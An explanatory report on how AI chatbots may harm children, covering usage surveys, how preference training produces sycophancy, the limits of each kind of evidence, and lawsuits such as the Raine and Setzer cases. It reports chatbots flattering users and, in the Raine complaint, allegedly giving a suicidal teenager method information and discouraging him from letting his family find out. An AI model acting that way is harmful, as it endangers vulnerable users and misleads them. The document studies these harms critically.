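# Harms of AI chatbots to children and communities, and how use by a billion people changes the stakes

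## How children use chatbots, and what counts as harm

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and can converse on almost any subject. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, made them popular. Most teenagers in the United States now use one, and so do many children under the products' official minimum ages. Parents, doctors, companies and courts disagree about whether this harms children, how often and how badly. They also disagree about the harm to communities whose members use chatbots more than others do or have fewer people to turn to.

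### The products

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, can help with many kinds of tasks, from explaining fractions to discussing a break-up. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are mainly for friendship, romance or role-play, and their users typically talk to a character with a name and a personality.

A good deal of AI also reaches children inside other products. Search engines place AI-written summaries above their results, Snapchat includes a chatbot called My AI, and Meta offers one inside its social apps. Some toy makers put a language model into a doll or stuffed animal, so even a child who cannot yet type can talk to it. Children do not have to seek out this kind of AI or sign up for it. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that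 75% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI search summaries, more than had used a chatbot.

The type of chatbot is only a rough guide to how a child uses it. A teenager can confide in ChatGPT without ever opening a companion app, or ask a Character.AI persona for help with history homework. So counting companion-app users doesn't reliably measure how many children use chatbots for company.

### How training can produce flattery

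A language model fresh from its first round of training can continue any text, but it is not much of an assistant. Developers usually make it into one with the help of human preferences, by a method with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A person picks the reply they like better.
3. From many thousands of such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score.
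4. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces replies with high scores.

In the standard version of step 3, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two replies' scores. This chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best match people's choices.

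That formula doesn't measure whether a reply is true or good for the person who reads it. Those qualities affect the score only to the extent that the people choosing between replies notice and reward them. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that all her friends secretly hate her. One reply agrees that they sound toxic and tells her she deserves better. Another asks what happened and offers a less gloomy reading. If people choose the first even slightly more often, the reward model scores agreement higher, and the chatbot becomes more likely to agree. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk.

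In their research review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) call chatbots "structurally vulnerable" to sycophancy for this reason. They cite experiments in which a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people more sure of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else. These changes in attitude do not show that anyone's mental health changed. Sycophancy also varies between models and between versions of the same model. To reduce it, developers can instruct raters to give flattering answers lower scores.

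Three other features may strengthen the effect. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations. A reply that mentions last week's exam feels personal, and the child doesn't have to explain everything again, but memory can also carry a bad idea from one conversation into the next. Chatbots are also available at any hour and answer within seconds, which even a close friend can't always do. Finally, they have a human-like manner, writing "I", expressing sympathy and increasingly speaking aloud. According to Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app*, 63% of the app's users talk to it out loud.

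Nagata and colleagues report that people who see more humanity and empathy in a chatbot tend to be more attached to it and to have more problems with their use of it. The chatbot's design may well cause the attachment, but people who are already attached might also come to see more empathy in it.

### Why adolescents may be more susceptible

Most of what researchers say about how chatbots might harm children is theory, much of it carried over from earlier work on games, social media and the internet. One theory is that teenagers may find it harder to stop using a product that constantly rewards them, because the prefrontal networks that support self-control are still maturing while the limbic regions that drive emotional reactions already respond strongly. The compensatory use model holds that people turn to technology to make up for something missing, such as company or relief from distress.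 Adolescents may have more to make up for, because their friendships and sense of identity are still changing. Social displacement theory holds that time with a chatbot takes away from time spent learning to get along with people. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, and a child who hands over decisions and schoolwork may rely on the chatbot more and more.

These theories differ on whether distress or chatbot use comes first. If compensatory use is the main explanation, distress comes first and heavy chatbot use follows, so anyone who blames the chatbot has cause and effect reversed. If displacement is the main explanation, use comes first and loneliness follows. Both could be true of the same child, in a loop. Nagata and colleagues lean towards that view, suggesting that problematic use both grows out of existing vulnerabilities and amplifies them.

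The argument that adolescents are more susceptible to harm from chatbots has firmer evidence on one point, the age at which mental disorders begin. Nagata and colleagues note that about 62.5% emerge before the age of 25, and that onset peaks at 14.5 years. Adolescence is therefore a bad time to be exposed to a harmful influence. But many young people would become ill at that age even without a chatbot, which complicates nearly every claim about cause. A direct test of whether adolescents are more susceptible would compare them with adults using the same chatbot. Existing research on chatbots and mental health consists largely of one-off surveys, mostly of adults.

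### How many children use chatbots

Common Sense Media's survey is the most recent large count to include children under 13. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 online between March 18 and 26, 2026, reaching them through parents on its standing panel. It found that 67% had used an AI chatbot. The share rose with age, from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. Overall, 86% had used AI of some kind, and 24% used it every day.

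The margin of sampling error is plus or minus 3.8 percentage points, and wider for each age group, but the response rate deserves more attention. Of the families SSRS invited, 85% completed the survey, but the cumulative response rate is only 4% when it includes people who declined to join the panel. SSRS weighted the answers to match the population on age, sex, race, region and other traits, including how often the parent goes online. This weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how relaxed a parent is about AI. The survey's examples of chatbots also included no companion apps, so a child who used only Character.AI might have answered no.

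For teenagers, the best comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, which surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% used chatbots and 28% did so daily, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Teens used ChatGPT most (59%), followed by Gemini (23%) and Meta AI (20%), while 9% used Character.AI. Around seven in ten Black and Hispanic teens used chatbots, compared with 58% of White teens. Character.AI use was twice as common in households with incomes below $75,000 (14%) as in richer ones (7%).

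The census figures for teenagers are somewhat higher than Pew's. The gap could be due to six months of growth, or to the difference between asking whether teens use chatbots and asking whether they have ever tried one. Either way, a clear majority of American teenagers have used a chatbot, and more than half of children aged 9 to 12 seem to have used one too.

Most of this use is mundane. Among children in the census who had used any AI, 89% had used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork. Fewer had used it for more personal purposes, though 57% had asked about their health or body and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of the Pew survey, found that 16% of teens had used a chatbot for casual conversation. It also found that only about half of parents thought their teen used chatbots, compared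 with the 64% of teens who said they did.

Figures for worldwide use come from the companies. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. CTV News reported that the count had been 900 million in late February. The actual number of people may be lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted signed-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

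Google announced in August 2026 that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. A month earlier, it gave a similar figure for AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. These totals overlap heavily, and weekly users can't be added to monthly ones. For AI inside social apps, there is only an upper bound on reach. Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that 3.64 billion people used the company's apps each day, a count that includes people who don't use its AI. It is safe to say that more than a billion people use chatbots, but the number of children among them is a guess because none of these figures separates children from adults.

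### Asking a chatbot about feelings

Clinicians worry most about young people turning to chatbots for emotional help. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025 for the research institute RAND. In it, 19.2% of respondents said they had at some point asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8.2 million young people. A year earlier, the team had found 13.1% using slightly different wording. The rise is probably real, but the change in wording makes its size uncertain, and the share of people who have ever used a product for something tends to grow the longer the product has been around.

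Among those who had asked for such advice, 42.8% did so at least once a month and 5.8% daily or almost daily, and 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues point out that sycophancy could produce such high ratings whatever the quality of the advice.

In the same survey, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Both figures come from fewer than 200 respondents, so the 63.3% could easily be off by seven points or more. Even so, most of these conversations seem to take place without any adult knowing. That isn't a harm in itself, since children keep diaries private too, but it means no adult is in a position to notice bad advice.

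Other surveys give very different numbers for what sounds like the same behaviour.

| Survey | Who and when | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all children |
| McBain and colleagues | US, ages 12–21, November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
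| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

Age explains part of the gap. In the RAND survey, people aged 18 to 21 made up two-fifths of the weighted sample, and 24.1% of them had sought such advice. The published shares imply a rate of about 16% for those under 18. That is much closer to Pew's 12%, and sampling error could explain much of the remaining difference.

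Wording probably explains most of the remaining difference. "Emotional support" sounds like something people seek in a crisis, while "personal problems" can include a minor quarrel. Common Sense Media also asked about any kind of AI and counted use "less than once a month", an answer chosen by 14% of AI users. At the low end, a survey of 24,132 students in England found 2.7%, but its country, age range, period and question were all different. Because the surveys asked different questions, it would be a mistake to average their figures, pick the one that suits an argument, or quote one without its question.

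Few children seem to turn to a chatbot before a person. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among the least happy children, however, 16% chose a chatbot.

### Exposure, harm and cause

All the numbers so far describe use. Use is not harm, and disputes about chatbots often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

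*Exposure* is contact with something that could cause harm. If a girl asks how to lose weight quickly and the chatbot gives her a plan for eating 600 calories a day, she has been exposed, even if she ignores it, laughs at it or shows it to her mother. In the census, one in six young chatbot users had been exposed to something they felt was not OK for their age.

*Harm* is an actual worsening in a child's life, such as an eating disorder, a suicide attempt, a lost friendship, or an arithmetic skill that never develops. It is not always clear what qualifies. Common Sense Media counts a child as showing signs of AI dependency if the child would find a month without AI hard, struggles to start or finish homework without it, or sometimes feels that AI understands them better than most people do. By this measure, 29% of young AI users show at least one sign. But many adults would find a month without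 a search engine hard, and few people would call that harm. Emotional reliance, meaning an attachment that crowds out relationships, obligations or well-being, is a stricter concept and a better candidate for harm.

*Harm caused by the product* is harm that would not have happened, or would have been milder, without it. If N children use chatbots, a share p₁ of them suffer some outcome, and a share p₀ of the same children (the baseline rate) would have suffered it without chatbots, then the net number of cases due to chatbots is N × (p₁ − p₀). This number is negative if chatbots prevent more cases than they cause.

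Baseline rates of suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among teenagers are high. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which 20.4% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% had attempted it. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 200 of every thousand typical high-school users would have considered suicide, and some of them would have told a chatbot. A record of such a conversation before a death therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The high baseline also makes a real effect hard to detect. If chatbots raised the 20.4% by one percentage point, a great many more teenagers would consider suicide, but a survey of a thousand people could not reliably detect the increase.

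Whether a chatbot counts as harmful also depends on what it is compared with. Without it, a child might have talked to a parent, searched a forum full of worse advice, or told no one. The chatbot can instead be compared with a version that has better safeguards. A chatbot could be better for a child than nothing and still do damage that a more careful design would have avoided, so people who say chatbots help and people who say they harm are sometimes both right.

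### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can in principle observe p₁, but they can never observe p₀ for the same children. The kinds of evidence differ mainly in how well they estimate p₀. The usual ranking, from weakest to strongest evidence of cause, is individual cases, audits, surveys, longitudinal studies and randomised trials.

Individual cases come from lawsuits, medical reports and journalism. A full transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote, in what order, and what the child did next. If the child acted on a specific piece of advice, there can be strong evidence that the advice caused the harm in that case. Cases can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but they can't show how common it is, because conversations that end well usually go unreported.

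In an audit, researchers pose as users, often children, send prepared messages and grade the replies. Because they control the messages, they can attribute differences in the replies to the product, and they can repeat the test after an update. Audits measure exposure under test conditions, but not how often real children send such messages or what happens to those who do. A short script may also miss problems that appear only after weeks of conversation.

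In cross-sectional studies, which include all the surveys above, researchers question real children once. This is the right way to measure prevalence, and it can also reveal associations. In the census, for example, the children who used AI most were also lonelier, but Common Sense Media itself cautions that one survey cannot show which came first, or whether something else explains both. Self-report is another weakness, especially when researchers recruit children through their parents. Common Sense Media plans to survey new groups of children in coming years, which will track the trend in the population but still won't show which came first, because it won't follow individual children over time.

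Longitudinal studies follow the same children over time. If distress in spring predicts heavier chatbot use in autumn, but heavier use in spring does not predict more distress in autumn, it is more likely that distress leads to chatbot use than the reverse. These studies are better at showing which came first than at showing cause. Bullying that starts between the spring and autumn surveys could increase both distress and chatbot use, and the children who are struggling most may drop out of the study.

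Randomised trials solve this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, and the group without the chatbot provides the missing p₀. In practice, though, trials tend to be short and to rely on volunteers, and no ethics board would let researchers assign a suicidal teenager to use a chatbot that they suspect makes things worse.

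The other obstacle is the number of people a trial would need to detect rare harms. Suppose chatbot use doubled the yearly rate of some grave outcome from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. By the standard formula, a trial with the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 235,000 people in each group. No university can run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, by randomly assigning them different versions of a safeguard. Everyone else has to study the rarest and worst harms through individual cases and records, which provide the weakest evidence about cause.

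## The case that chatbots are already harming many children

Bereaved parents, the attorneys general of nine American states, and groups such as Common Sense Media and the JED Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, hold that chatbots have already done serious harm to many children. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer and can sue companies on the public's behalf. These critics differ in emphasis, but put together their case runs like this:

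1. Companies build chatbots in ways that win trust and prolong use.
2. They knew that this was risky.
3. They let children in anyway.
4. Some of those children died or came to serious harm.
5. The cases we know about are a small fraction of the real number.

Lawsuits can test most of this, but the claim about the real number needs evidence of another kind.

### Design, warnings and age limits

Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument about design. They filed it against OpenAI after the suicide of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian. It lists features of GPT-4o, the model Adam talked to: memory that was on by default, and replies that used phrases like "I understand", flattered him and often ended with an offer to keep talking. The Raines allege that OpenAI chose these features to make users dependent and so gain market share.

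Anyone who used ChatGPT at the time could see the features, but the motive is only alleged. Training on human preferences can produce flattery that nobody intended, and memory has innocent uses, such as helping with homework. But motive may matter less than the complaint's tone suggests, because a product can be dangerous even if its makers meant well.

The evidence that companies knew of the risks is uneven. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report, which warned that GPT-4 could produce "undesirable content" in response to unsafe requests. So OpenAI knew of the general problem two years before Adam died. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event in May 2024, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They rely on press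 reports for the one-week figure.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they seem. Both complaints quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about an update released two weeks after Adam's death. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told a dozen AI companies in a letter to stop hurting children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The letter was mainly about sexual conversations and also came after he died, so it is more relevant to what companies did next.

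OpenAI's rules set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission under 18. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does nothing to check that users meet these rules, and that the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025 work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. It also says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. The complaint gives no source for that number, but it is plausible because more than half of American children aged 9 to 12 seem to have used a chatbot. In Adam's case, according to his parents, ChatGPT's memory of him included his age, which was 16.

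### Why the families call a chatbot a defective product

Under American product-liability law, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff must also show that the defect was a substantial factor in the injury, but not that it was the only cause.

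The Raines argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer. ChatGPT refuses to print the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it refuse, yet ChatGPT never stopped a conversation with Adam about suicide. The comparison is effective but incomplete, because refusing someone a free book does little harm, while cutting off a suicidal teenager could leave him more alone. But the family's argument doesn't depend on ending the conversation, since a chatbot can keep talking to a boy in distress and still decline to tell him about suicide methods.

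Before the product claims reach a jury, the plaintiffs have to show that a chatbot is a product, because these rules do not cover services. National Law Review notes that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, and that the product claims would fail if a judge agreed. The Raines also allege negligence, which can apply to services.

Chatbot companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In a case against social media companies, a court ruled in March 2025 that this protection covers claims about other people's content but not about a platform's own design, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Chatbot companies seem to have even less protection, since their own models generate the text.

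### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida in 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself at 14 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025).

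The complaint reproduced the last messages in Sewell's romantic role-play with the character. The character asked him to come home to her, and he answered that he could right away. He had earlier told her about his suicidal thoughts. Someone who knows what followed will read the exchange as an invitation to die, but on its own it looks like ordinary romantic fiction. This is one reason a filter that checks messages one at a time could miss it.

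Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let the product claims proceed because they concerned specific design features. The ruling was important for other families, but it was narrower than the headline "product, not speech" implies, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

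### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and the rules for learner drivers. By late autumn he was asking why he felt no happiness, and in December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him when he was anxious. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape. A therapist might say much the same, but would then assess the danger and involve other people.

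Later replies are much harder to defend. The complaint quotes exchanges in which ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, told him he did not owe his parents survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed that their chat be "the first place where someone actually sees you". Adam died on April 11, 2025.

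The complaint also alleges that by March 2025, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. By its count, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's software for detecting dangerous content flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the number flagged each week rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April.

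The 1,275 mentions must include replies that urged Adam to get help. The complaint is vague about the flags. It says that OpenAI's systems recorded them in real time, but the family filed before OpenAI had to hand over any internal records. Their lawyers may have run the company's publicly available detection tool on Adam's messages afterwards. If so, the flags show only what OpenAI could have noticed.

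OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, saying that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Futurism quotes a passage in which OpenAI blames any harm at least partly on Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT.

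Much of this is compatible with the family's account. A chatbot can refer a boy to a crisis line 100 times and also discourage him from letting his family find out. The two sides don't really disagree about his earlier suicidal thoughts either, since the complaint quotes Adam saying he had felt suicidal since he was about 11. Those thoughts make it unlikely that ChatGPT started his distress, but they don't settle whether he would have died that April without it. The misuse defence seems weaker, because suicidal thoughts are so common at that age that a company that admits teenagers can expect some of them to bring up the subject.

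The case is still open. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's courts have combined it with similar suits in a single proceeding in San Francisco. (Tech Justice Law has a stake in the case, since its lawyers also represent the Raines.) By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A father in Lebanon whose son died at 15 filed one of the newer suits. The families do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, and the litigation could take years.

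### The states' suits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. It accuses them of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance by advertising ChatGPT as safe for families while concealing its dangers. Florida seeks damages and an order to stop these practices, among other remedies.

The complaint is long and angry, but it adds little new evidence about individual children. It mostly cites news articles, published studies and other lawsuits, and its account of Adam's death comes from the Raines' complaint. Most of the other people it describes are adults, including several who committed murder.

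The complaint's more useful evidence about children comes from research, including a Florida Atlantic University survey in which 13% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had been exposed to suicidal messages, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. Those are high figures for exposure, but they do not measure how many teenagers came to harm. The complaint goes too far in claiming that every investigation of adolescents' use of ChatGPT leads to the same result. In the RAND survey, more than nine in ten young people who had asked a chatbot for emotional advice found it at least somewhat helpful.

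On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They say ChatGPT imitates compassion to win trust, and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches some users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also says it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Another demand, which has little to do with children, is to restrict OpenAI's work on AI that can improve itself.

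OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is good evidence about typical use, but it may not reflect how the teenagers described in the lawsuits used ChatGPT. If 1% of teenage users spent four hours a day on it, they would add only 2.4 minutes to the average.

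The timing of the allegations is another difficulty for the states. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that they may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. In October, Common Sense Media said that some of the new version's protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers something safe.

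None of the nine state suits had come to trial by early December 2026. Even if the states win, the verdicts may provide little evidence about whether chatbots caused harm, because a state can win a consumer-protection case by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that its product led to any particular child's death.

### The cases that reached the news

Most people know of these deaths from news reports. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) systematically searched Google News for articles about a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated around the time of using a chatbot. They found 71 articles about 36 cases. Among the 61 articles that gave a clear outcome, the most common were suicide (35) and admission to a psychiatric hospital (12). Among articles about children,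 19 of 21 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

The figures count articles, and a widely reported death can appear in many of them, so they don't show that 19 children died. The high share of deaths also reflects what editors consider news, since they would not run a story about a teenager who slept badly for a month because of a chatbot.

The evidence in the reports was thin. More than half relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited a police or medical document. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation, and in 38 the person's psychiatric history was missing or unclear. Chung and colleagues warn that descriptions of dependence on a chatbot often reflect what relatives or journalists believed, and that the reports cannot show whether chatbots caused the harm or how often it happens. They still consider the risk credible enough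 to deserve proper monitoring.

The study also found that lawsuits and news coverage go together. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives a reporter a story, someone to blame and a set of documents, so the deaths that lead to litigation become the most visible ones. The timing fits this explanation, because the search went back to November 2022 but every article that qualified appeared after mid-September 2025, at least three weeks after the Raines filed their lawsuit.

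### From known cases to a real number

Even a complete chat log can't answer every question about a death. In Adam's case, the most telling exchange may be the one in which he thought of letting someone find out, because the chatbot's reply discouraged a step that could have brought help. But nobody can know whether he would have taken that step, or whether help would have come in time. The log also leaves out whatever he didn't type, such as a conversation with a friend or a bad day at school. Both sides choose what to quote from thousands of messages. A jury that sees all of them and hears from people who knew him will be better able to judge than anyone who has read only the complaint.

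It is reasonable to think that many more cases remain hidden. The Raines discovered Adam's conversations only because they searched his devices after his death. Most young people who ask chatbots for emotional advice tell nobody, few families want a public lawsuit, and harm short of death rarely leads to one.

Chatbots may not have caused the harm in some of the known cases, though. Even if chatbots had no effect, some grieving families would find alarming messages and blame the chatbot.

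A rough estimate therefore needs two numbers that can't be worked out from the lawsuits: t, the share of reported cases in which the chatbot made the difference, and d, the share of all such real cases that anyone reports. If R is the number of reported cases, the number of real cases is R × t / d. For the 33 San Francisco suits, that number is 1,650 if the chatbot made the difference in half of them and only one real case in 100 leads to a suit there. It is about seven if the chatbot made the difference in a tenth of them and half of all real cases lead to a suit.

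R is not an exact count of injured children. Some of the San Francisco plaintiffs are adults or their families. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states' complaints share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they do not represent eight separate investigations. The number of suits also depends on what lawyers expect to win, so a favourable ruling or a large settlement can bring in more suits even if no more children have been harmed. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July 2026 plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on social media, which Bernard and Hendrix suspect has made attorneys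 general keener to sue.

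## The case that serious harm is rare, outweighed by benefits, or not yet shown

People who doubt that chatbots are doing great damage to children tend to hold one of two views. Chatbot companies and some clinicians think the products do more good than harm. They argue that dangerous conversations are a tiny share of the total, that many young people have nobody else to turn to, and that most of those who ask a chatbot for help say they got it. Sceptical researchers don't claim a net benefit, but argue that nobody has yet shown that chatbots leave children worse off, since distressed children may be the most likely to use them. They add that adults once had similar fears about radio and comic books.

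These views support each other less than they seem to. The evidence of benefit is also thin, and a consistent sceptic would judge it as strictly as the evidence of harm.

### How rare dangerous replies are

OpenAI defends ChatGPT partly by citing its own estimates of how few conversations involve suicide or other emergencies. The nearest independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. A second model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers later checked the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of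 all replies might have done harm.

That is about one reply in 1,100, but each conversation contained many replies. Without the screening, 22 people, or nearly 1% of participants, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply in a single short chat. The figure excludes any bad advice the screening missed.

Two to three weeks later, brief questionnaires showed that roughly 6–8% of participants had become noticeably more depressed or anxious. The share was about the same whether they had discussed their problems or chatted about hobbies. This supports the companies' case in one respect, because it shows how many people get worse soon after talking to a chatbot for reasons probably unrelated to its advice.

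We can't conclude much from the trial about children in crisis, though. The participants were adults from the general population who had one brief conversation, mostly about minor problems, and Luettgau and colleagues warn against concluding that AI advice is safe in general. They also found that three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe. So if a chatbot gives bad advice, there's a fair chance that someone will act on it.

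### Young people with no other help

Many young people who need treatment don't get it. McBain and colleagues note that about four in ten American teenagers with major depression in the past year report receiving no mental health services. According to the clinical researcher Nicholas Jacobson, the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)). A chatbot is free or cheap, answers at two in the morning, and doesn't require a parent to book an appointment. For a teenager who would otherwise tell no one, even mediocre advice might be an improvement. People who want tighter rules often accept this point. Pursuit's *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, for example, says many young people turn to bots because human help feels out of reach.

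The RAND survey only partly supports this argument. Its published figures imply that about seven in ten of the young people who had asked a chatbot for emotional advice had not discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months. But some of them may have had help from a counsellor or relative, and others may have been only briefly upset. For the remaining three in ten or so, the chatbot was an addition to medical care. Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely to have asked a chatbot (27.7%) than those who had not (about 17%), probably because they had more to ask about.

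The shortage of therapists makes a good chatbot more valuable, but it doesn't show that the available chatbots are good. The shortage also makes a bad chatbot more dangerous, because a teenager without a therapist has no professional who might notice that the advice is wrong.

Chatbots have benefits besides emotional support, and restrictions can remove those too. Character.AI banned users under 18 in November 2025. Researchers who study how teenagers use such products argue in Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that the ban also ended playful and creative experiments. Even researchers who document harm tend to acknowledge benefits. In Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, Sameer Hinduja, whose survey Florida cites in its lawsuit, calls the technology "not yet consistently safe" for young people rather than dangerous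 in itself.

### What it means when users say a chatbot helped

In the RAND survey, more than nine in ten young people who had asked for emotional advice found it helpful, but most of them chose "somewhat helpful", and only 25% called it very helpful. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), written by one of the survey's authors, doesn't treat the result as reassuring. It says the growth in this use "should end any illusion that this is a speculative problem".

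A more basic objection is that people may rate flattery as helpful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to make amends. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

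So people can rate advice highly even when it makes their judgement worse. The experiment doesn't show that this happened in the RAND survey, because a quarrel with a flatmate differs from depression, and a lonely teenager may be right to value a sympathetic reply.

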